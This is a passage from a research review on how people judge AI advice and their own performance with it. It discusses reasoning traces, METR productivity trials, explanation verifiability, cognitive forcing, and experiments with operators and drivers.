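A simpler explanation for much of the overestimation, which has little to do with traces, may be that participants were wrong mainly about how accurate the AI was. In the two groups that saw reasoning, participants rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 77 or 78 out of 100. Someone who believes that about three-quarters of the AI's answers are right, and corrects a few of the others, will reasonably expect a score of about eight. But the researchers had picked problems on which the AI was right only half the time. If this explanation is correct, telling participants how accurate the AI was on such problems might have reduced the overestimation more than any change to the display.

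### Easy reading taken for good work

Fernandes and colleagues favour another explanation, called processing fluency. People judge how well they understand something partly by how easily they take it in. A language model writes smoothly, which makes its reasoning easy to follow, so readers may wrongly believe they could have produced the argument themselves or spotted its flaws. About 31% of participants who saw full traces said they used them as a guide, and one wrote that the step-by-step reasoning had increased their confidence in choosing the right answer.

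The researchers tested this idea with mediation analysis, estimating how much of the traces' effect on overestimation passed through trust and how much through enjoyment. Both kinds of trace raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, each standard deviation of enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. The product of these two numbers is the estimated effect through enjoyment, about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of one question out of ten. That is about a fifth of the total difference in overestimation between full traces and bare answers.

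The path is statistically significant, but it is weak support for the fluency account. Nobody measured how easy the traces were to read. The enjoyment scale covers interest, excitement and novelty, and a person can find a text exciting without finding it easy. Participants also rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so believing they had done well may have raised their enjoyment ratings.

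The analysis also doesn't establish Fernandes and colleagues' conclusion that enjoyment matters and trust doesn't. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.65), and each predicted overestimation about equally well by itself. When both were entered together, only enjoyment remained significant, but its coefficient (0.15) was not much larger than trust's (0.09).

The answer-only group never saw a trace but still overestimated their performance by 1.74 questions, so a trace's fluency can't explain their error. Their overestimate was more than two-thirds as large as the full-trace group's, which was 2.44 questions.

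Expectation might account for some of this shared error. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work by Kosch and colleagues (2023) and Kloft and colleagues (2024) on what both call a placebo effect of AI, in which people expect to do better because they believe an AI is helping them. Kloft and colleagues found this effect even when the AI was described negatively. All three groups had an AI, so a placebo effect would raise estimates in all three, which matches the table. The trace experiment couldn't test this explanation because it had neither a group that worked without AI nor one that wrongly believed it had AI help.

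### Time saved and effort saved

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested whether people know how much time AI saves on simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, explaining how to boil an egg or summarising an article. Of 1,237 participants, 401 predicted how long the 24 tasks would take, and 836 did some of them, either alone or with the language model GPT-4o, while a hidden timer recorded how long each task took. The researchers discarded wrong and careless answers, so the times compared were for acceptable work only.

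People expected AI to save them about 68 seconds per task. When they imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead, they expected to save 17 seconds. Their predictions for working alone were within three seconds of the real average. But tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted, nearly as much as the time they had expected AI to save.

AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but no measurable time on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but it added almost two. The model replied in about three seconds, but people also spent time writing prompts and reading its answers, which were long and hard to follow on the logic problem.

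People who used AI found the work easier. They rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the reduction was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks, whereas the reduction in time was significant for only three. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse effort with time, so they assume a task that felt easy was also quick. But the people who made the predictions hadn't just done the tasks, so a feeling of ease couldn't have misled them unless they remembered it from using AI before, and experience with AI didn't predict the size of the error. People who said they disliked thinking did expect larger time savings, which fits the explanation a little better.

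The study shows that people are too hopeful about AI before they start. It can't show what they believe after they finish, because the predictions and the times came from separate samples.

### Developers who felt faster

A trial with professional programmers does show that. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each job.

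The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but jobs took 19% longer when they could use it. If a job would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it would have taken 119 minutes when they could use it, and they would have believed it took 80. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even at 2% the developers' estimate was off by more than 20 percentage points.

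Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6 with how long the jobs took, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. They also recorded their own working times, so their final estimate contradicted figures they had supplied themselves. Like the participants in the study by Yu and colleagues, they judged their own pace fairly well but were poor at judging how AI affected it.

Developers find it hard to judge from experience whether AI saves them time, because after fixing a bug with AI they never find out how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said the work took less effort that way, so they may have judged the time by the effort, as Yu and colleagues propose people do.

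Both experiments show that people misjudge how AI affects their performance. Neither varied explanations, so they don't show whether seeing the AI's reasons would make the error larger or smaller.

### METR's later measurements

The slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects the developers already knew very well. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18%, although the interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, and the interval also included zero.

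METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones where AI would have helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If the returning developers were in fact 18% faster, the 20% gain that developers wrongly perceived in early 2025 would have been about right by the time of this later study.

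Reported gains have also grown. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When the same people estimated how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Both answers could be honest and even correct. A researcher with AI can build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day and count that as a large gain in speed, even though they wouldn't have thought the chart worth making without AI. But METR doubts the highest claims. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

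In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave even larger estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into answering. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how much staff exaggerated, because a company speeds up less than each of its employees does.

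METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) avoids the problem of withheld jobs by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. That is strong evidence of how quickly the tools are improving. But the pilot compared one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much time people save compared with working unaided, which is what developers misjudged in 2025. No measurement since then has compared the actual saving with people's estimates of it, so the size of the error with current tools is unknown.

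### Correcting the estimate

Participants in the trace experiment overestimated their scores by about two questions despite being offered money for an exact estimate, though the £0.40 on offer was a small incentive. Those who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than the rest.

Feedback might do better, depending on what it is about. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Some had received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people more aware of their own thinking. It reduced how much they handed over to the AI, but made no significant difference to the accuracy of their predictions. Every group underestimated its score, by between half a question and one question. The group that had worked without AI underestimated the most, though the differences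 between groups could be due to chance. Using AI evidently does not always lead people to overestimate their performance. Whether they do may depend on the difficulty of the test and on whether they are judging finished work or predicting a result.

A more direct remedy is to tell people which of their answers were right, though that requires someone to know.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask users for their own tentative solution while it prepares its response, so that they can compare the two. About 21% of the people who saw full traces, and 29% of those who saw summaries, described doing this unprompted. Writing down an answer first at least lets people see afterwards how much of the final result was theirs, which is otherwise hard to reconstruct once they have read the AI's version.

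The experiment gives little reason to think that people do better when they form their own view first. The researchers hid the AI's answer behind a button in the full-trace group to encourage this, and that group had the lowest scores and the largest overestimates. However, those participants had already read the AI's reasoning by the time they reached the button, and nothing made them commit to an answer. A fair test would ask people for their answer before showing them any of the AI's text, and this experiment didn't require anyone to work that way.

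Explanations may still help people judge their own accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations of a prediction model did so, particularly when they showed where the person and the AI had reasoned differently. Those explanations reflected how the model worked, whereas a language model's reasoning trace can differ from the computation that produces its answer.

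People who know that they tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them can try to correct for it. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey, and METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their estimates after seeing the 2025 trial. It acknowledges that they may have overcorrected, or that AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

A company that wants to measure how AI affects its working time, rather than guess, can copy the trial by listing jobs in advance, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and logging the hours. The comparison gets harder to run as the tools improve, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

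## What lets people tell good machine advice from bad

Misjudging a total score or the time saved does less harm if people can still spot a machine's bad advice. Supporters of explanations expect reasons to help people do this, while those who think explanations mainly persuade expect reasons to make bad advice harder to reject. Experiments have found both effects, so the result must depend on the explanation, the task or the person.

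### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the machine's answer is right. In their main example, if a program reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the program also draws its route, the person can check much more quickly by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes the program got wrong, so the two can do well together even if the program is worse at mazes than the person.

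Highlighting the factors that counted most in a house valuation doesn't let a buyer check the price. Suppose a program values a house at £300,000 and highlights floor area and neighbourhood. A buyer can agree that both matter and still not know whether the right figure is £250,000. The highlights might reveal a mistake, such as a garage counted as a bedroom, but the figure could still be wrong without one. Even a perfect valuer would sometimes be wrong, because two identical houses can sell for different prices. Fok and Weld list apartment prices, income and reoffending among the predictions that highlights don't let people check.

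They give two reasons why looking for blunders often fails. A machine can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, so there is no blunder to notice. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

The same kind of explanation can settle one question and not another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may be scathing. In the maze, a drawn route can prove that there is a way through, but if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one route proves very little, and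 people would need the shortest route to each exit to answer it.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The team managed this in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people needed only the AI's answer and confidence to do so.

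Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves after the results were known, and some cases could have fitted in either group. They classed the arguments about law-school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as uncheckable, but in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's arguments about the same kind of question helped people recover from its wrong answers. The circuit-board heatmap, which workers could check at a glance, supports Fok and Weld more clearly.

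When people can't check an answer, they can still use what they know about the machine. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, the warning about an AI's weakness gave people this kind of knowledge.

### Whether a check is worth the effort

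An explanation helps people catch bad advice only if they check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online worked out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually about 80%, close to what people managed alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

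On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. A small maze is easy to solve unaided, so the route saves little work. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people with the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, presumably because following the words through the maze is laborious. It didn't increase overreliance either, as it should have if people are reassured simply by being given a reason.

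Making the error more obvious helped further. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

effort of checking < (1 − p) × d × L

where p is the machine's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that a check would let the person put right, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and a check always leads to the right answer. With 50 cents at stake, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort per maze, and with one cent at stake it is worth a fifth of a cent. If the machine is right 98% of the time, even the 50-cent maze justifies only one cent of effort. People therefore have less reason to check as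 machines improve, even when the explanations are good. The 2023 vehicle-planning experiment, in which a fuller display helped only people who expected errors, fits this pattern.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong route crossed a wall, so a careful person could always catch the error. With a house price, d may be close to zero, and then neither higher stakes nor a clearer display would give the buyer a reason to study the explanation. The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but under conditions that many real tasks don't meet.

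### Finding the faulty step

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces and asked 50 people which step, if any, was wrong.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning | People who liked it best overall |
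|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan first, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Reusable template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People located far more errors in plain step-by-step reasoning than in a plan followed by a solution, possibly because a plan gives them more to read without adding anything to check. The difference in false alarms, 7.7% versus 19.2%, is much less certain. Each person judged only one problem in each format, so the gap probably amounts to about three judgements.

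Lim and colleagues found that the format that splits a problem into smaller questions produced the most false alarms, even though more people picked it than any other as the best for locating errors. The evidence is less clear for the point they stress, that people preferred formats that were worse for checking. The plan beat plain reasoning in overall preference by only two people, and plain reasoning got the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how far people would rely on it.

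For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the ranking. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats and may have spotted some errors by comparing versions, which someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot can't do.

### Sources and contradictions

Readers often can't check a language model's explanation from the text alone, because the same model produced both the answer and the reasons. A link to an outside source gives them something else to compare the answer with. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers that the researchers had prepared using real chatbots and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They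 varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion view predicts. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, but made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources should therefore improve accuracy no matter how good the model is.

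In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, the model contradicted itself, as it would by saying that Tokyo had hosted more Summer Olympics than Paris and then listing two for Tokyo and three for Paris. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. This is the best argument for showing a model's reasons, since an answer alone can't reveal such a contradiction. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. They happened to occur on three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

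Kim and colleagues cite work showing that AI search engines often link to pages that don't support the engines' answers. People also need time to follow the links. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, people who saw sources, an explanation or both were more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

### Bad reasons for good advice

If people detect bad advice by looking for contradictions and other flaws in its explanation, they will sometimes reject good advice that is badly explained. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 136 people identify 12 birds each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds. Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird, and others saw three photographs that the AI had classed as similar. For half of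 the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the explanation didn't fit the species the AI had named. For example, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but showed photographs of three other species.

On the strength of a test beforehand, the researchers counted 83 participants as experts. The table shows the results for people who saw photographs.

| | Photographs fitted the AI's answer | Photographs didn't fit |
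|---|---|---|
| Non-experts who switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 91% | 65% |
| Experts who switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts who kept a right answer against wrong advice | 4% | 6% |
| Experts who kept a right answer against wrong advice | 29% | 57% |

Ill-fitting photographs made non-experts reject a good deal of right advice. They may have done the same to experts, although that difference could be chance. But they also warned experts off wrong advice, and photographs that fitted a wrong answer misled them. Non-experts gave up nearly all of their right answers either way, though they had so few that these two figures are rough. With written descriptions, a poor fit made little difference, perhaps because it takes knowledge of birds to see that a description is wrong. (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*,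 re-analysed the same 136 people and again found that the quality of the explanation affected non-experts more when the advice was right, so theirs isn't a second experiment.)

In this experiment, an ill-fitting explanation was no evidence that the AI's answer was wrong, because the researchers had made such explanations equally common for right and wrong answers. In a real system, it could be good evidence. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its explanation is flawed in 8 of those 80 and in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Then 12 of the 20 answers with flawed explanations are wrong, compared with 8 of the 80 with sound explanations. Someone who rechecked only the answers with flawed explanations would find more than half of the errors by checking a fifth of the cases. Developers could measure how strongly flawed explanations are associated with wrong answers before they tell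 users to treat a bad reason as a warning.

Bad explanations might also do harm that lasts after people stop using the machine. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people learned to tell apart three styles of architecture. They classified 12 buildings under one of four conditions, then six more without help. The AI's advice was always right, but for one group its explanations described features of the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone wrote descriptions of the three styles, which a language model scored.

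| Group | Correct with the AI | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

With the AI present, people did significantly worse with wrong explanations than with correct ones. The results don't establish the further claim in the paper's abstract that wrong explanations impaired procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task unaided. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had seen only the advice. They scored nine points lower than the group with correct explanations, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.085). They also scored higher than they had on a test before the experiment.

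Once the AI was gone, accuracy fell sharply in this group, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, and by about the same amount in the group with advice alone. One would expect such a drop when people lose an adviser that is never wrong. The evidence of lasting harm is instead in the written descriptions, which were significantly worse after wrong explanations than after advice alone. People seem to have learned from the correct labels to recognise the buildings, while picking up false ideas about what distinguishes them.

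### Making people think first

Changing how people work with a machine may also help, whatever its explanations are like. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. They asked 199 people to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these immediately. Others first had to decide for themselves, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

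| Ingredient correctly identified | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people working without it. The designs didn't raise overall accuracy. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when its advice was good, people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than four times in five, although rounding makes that threshold approximate.

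Deciding first was one of the three designs, and it did not differ significantly from the other two, so the experiment can't show that deciding first has any special benefit. It may have a drawback, because people often keep their first answer even when the AI's is better.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. They also describe a trade-off in which people dislike the designs that protect them most, but the evidence for this is weaker. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in average trust (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91 when advice appeared immediately) and liking (3.62 compared with 3.78) could be chance.

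On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly reduced the harm from bad advice only for people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, it helped both groups about equally.

### Finding out who was right

People could also learn from experience which explanations to doubt, if they found out afterwards whether the advice had been right. An operator who keeps seeing a route planner fail in fog will start to check its advice whenever it gives good visibility as a reason. The May 2026 version of *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* gives the fullest figures on this, in which a positive g means synergy. They come from a re-analysis of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024.

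| Condition | Measured differences | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated gap between these conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

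The data don't fully support that conclusion. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they controlled for other features of the experiments one at a time, but ten studies are too few to rule out that a combination of features explains it. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most five papers.

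In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the five, teams given explanations achieved synergy on beer reviews, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Synergy was also easier to achieve there because people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The idea remains plausible, and the studies tested it only weakly. Half of the results came from people who handled 30 cases or fewer, and most papers reported only an average over the whole session, which hides any improvement towards the end. A proper test would randomly assign both explanations and feedback, then measure how well people reject wrong advice in later cases.

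Even if feedback works in such a test, people in many jobs get it late or not at all. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

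## Do the findings hold for operators at controls and for clinicians?

Many experiments on explanations recruited people online to make short, separate decisions for small rewards. Someone who supervises a ship, a convoy or a hospital patient has training, several things to attend to at once and far more to lose. Training could make explanations more useful, because experts can check them against professional knowledge, but a busy expert may not have time to read them. Results from people at work vary. Heatmaps helped factory inspectors more than radiologists, and fuller displays made some air traffic controllers less willing to accept safe advice.

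### The first time a reliable aid is wrong

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system could develop nine faults, such as a leaking valve. When an alarm sounded, the students had to find the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen at a safe level. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

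Fourteen students worked by hand throughout. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One aid gave only the diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student approved it.

When the aids were right, students who used them identified almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students working by hand. The aided students also worked faster and reported less workload. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated one ordered the right repair after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two. They seem to have saved time by checking less.

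When the aid made its first mistake, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand identified the same fault correctly. The researchers had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. But they spent no longer on those readings than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking at something without seeing it.

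None of the aids gave reasons, so the experiment doesn't test explanations. But it does show that a trained operator can open information that contradicts the advice and still follow the advice, so explanations may need to do more than put extra information on the screen.

On average, students still did better with the aids. If those who rejected the wrong diagnosis then found the right one, the aided groups were right about 98% of the time across the 19 faults, including the one the aid misdiagnosed. At these rates, an aid would make students more accurate than working by hand if it was right more than about four times in five. But average accuracy is a poor guide when one wrong repair could leave the crew without oxygen.

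### Reasons for a convoy leader

The life-support experiment had a group working by hand but did not test explanations. The experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that suggests detours for a military convoy, did test them, but had no group planning routes without the agent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) varied how much of the agent's reasoning people saw.

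While leading the convoy, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander. The agent suggested 18 detours, six of which were wrong because the hazard on the original route had cleared or wasn't a real threat. Participants could spot these errors using information in the commander's messages.

In the first experiment, which Bhaskara's review covers, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour, and the agent's reasons covered both routes and the weight it gave each hazard. Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 for each of the three displays in the table.

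| Hazards on the map | What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 |
| Current route | Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| Current route | Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| Both routes | Suggestion and reason | 0.90 | 13.3 |
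| Both routes | Suggestion, reason and age of report | 1.50 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, giving people a reason cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions from more than half to about a fifth. People in all three groups rejected only about one of the 12 good suggestions. The reason therefore helped people catch errors without making them reject more good suggestions. This is the result supporters of explanations hope for, and the persuasion view doesn't predict it.

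Adding the report's age undid much of this benefit, yet trust was higher. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 54.4 in the group that saw only the reason and 61.6 in the group that also saw the report's age.

In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference. People accepted few wrong suggestions even without reasons, apparently because the fuller map gave them grounds to disagree. But they also made fewer correct decisions overall than people in the first experiment. The figures imply that they rejected nearly four of the 12 good suggestions, compared with about one in the first. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions, good or bad, though a comparison between two separate experiments can't establish this.

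The task also put participants under less time pressure than a real convoy would. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided.

### When a reason distracts from the map

Harbarth, Bodemer and Schnaubert (2024), in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, based a simpler task on the RoboLeader experiments and got the opposite result. Ninety people recruited online chose between two routes on 19 traffic maps, with no other task to distract them. A supposed AI recommended leaving the original route each time and was wrong on four of the maps. About half of the participants also saw a reason for the recommendation, such as an accident or snowfall that would cause a traffic jam.

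The median participant followed half of the wrong recommendations when they came with reasons and a quarter when they didn't. People given reasons also followed slightly fewer of the correct recommendations. Because reasons made people less accurate on both kinds of recommendation, they would have lowered overall accuracy however reliable the AI was.

Participants' self-reports suggested the opposite. Those who saw reasons scored lower on a questionnaire about their tendency to hand work over to AI and stop monitoring it (3.17 out of 5, compared with 3.46). Almost 88% of all participants said they hadn't trusted the AI blindly. As in the RoboLeader experiments, nobody chose routes without advice, so the study can't show whether either group did better than it would have alone.

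The explanations in the two tasks differed in how much they helped people check the automation. The convoy leader who read that the agent was avoiding fog could look for a message about whether the fog had cleared. On the traffic maps, the AI was wrong when the disruption wasn't on the original route, which people could see on the map. The text gave the cause of the disruption but not its location, so it didn't help them find the error. Harbarth and colleagues suggest that such details drew people's attention away from the map.

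This explanation fits Fok and Weld's argument that reasons help only when they make an answer easier to check. It would also mean that even a true reason can do harm, by giving people something plausible to read instead of the evidence.

Among people who saw the AI's reasons, those who expected it to be useful followed more of its wrong recommendations. Expectations made no clear difference among people who saw no reasons. Operators who already think well of a system may therefore be the most easily persuaded by its explanations.

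### Explaining the rules before the work starts

An operator with little time might do better with an explanation before the task than with one during it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested both in a simulation where people steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid advised them to turn left or right, and they had eight seconds to act. The aid was correct on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was needed.

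In an earlier study with a similar task, people followed the aid 71% of the time, less often than they should have. They followed 89% of its advice to turn right, which agreed with the rule that a ship should pass behind the other vessel, but only 63% of its advice to turn left, which went against the rule. Ships ended up more than twice as far apart when people followed the aid as when they didn't.

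For the first new experiment, the researchers changed the aid to take the rules into account, and told 72 psychology students that it did. The students followed its advice more often than people had in the earlier study, and steered more safely. The researchers credit the clearer instructions. But an aid that takes into account the rules people have just learned will give them fewer suggestions that look wrong, even if nobody explains how it works. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the changed advice.

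The second experiment tested a different form of transparency on its own. Half of the participants saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and this brought no benefit. People followed the aid less when a collision was harder to judge, because it made more mistakes on those problems and lost their trust. Pharmer and colleagues had predicted that people would rely on it more. In both experiments, how much people said they trusted the aid was only weakly related to how often they followed it.

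Everyone in the new experiments had the aid, so they don't show how well people would have steered without it.

### Messages from a braking car

Drivers have even less time. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself when something appeared in the road. About a second before the car braked, a voice told some drivers what it was about to do ("Car is braking"), others why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others both. The rest heard no message.

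Drivers who heard only what the car was doing left the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard the reason did so 1.06 times, the lowest figure of the four groups. According to the abstract, giving the reason led to better driving, but in the results, hearing the reason made no difference without the message about braking. The messages didn't significantly affect any of the other measures of safe driving, such as collisions and speeding.

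Koo and colleagues think hearing "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. Adding the reason may have kept their attention on the road. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure where drivers were looking or who the drivers thought was in control.

Drivers stayed on the road best when they heard both messages, but they also reported the most negative feelings with this combination. They reported the most positive feelings when they heard only the reason. They also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when it gave a reason. The published averages for drivers' feelings don't fit the scale described in the paper, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. A carmaker that chose messages by asking customers which they preferred would probably not pick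 the safest combination.

Comparison with the group that received no messages shows what the explanations added to the automation. Because nobody drove a car without automatic braking, the experiment doesn't show whether the braking made driving safer overall.

The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments, two of which used a real car on public roads instead of a simulator, with messages shown on a screen. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, and advance messages eased their anxiety, but too much information overwhelmed them. These findings are more about drivers' feelings than about safety.

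### A larger benefit in human-factors research

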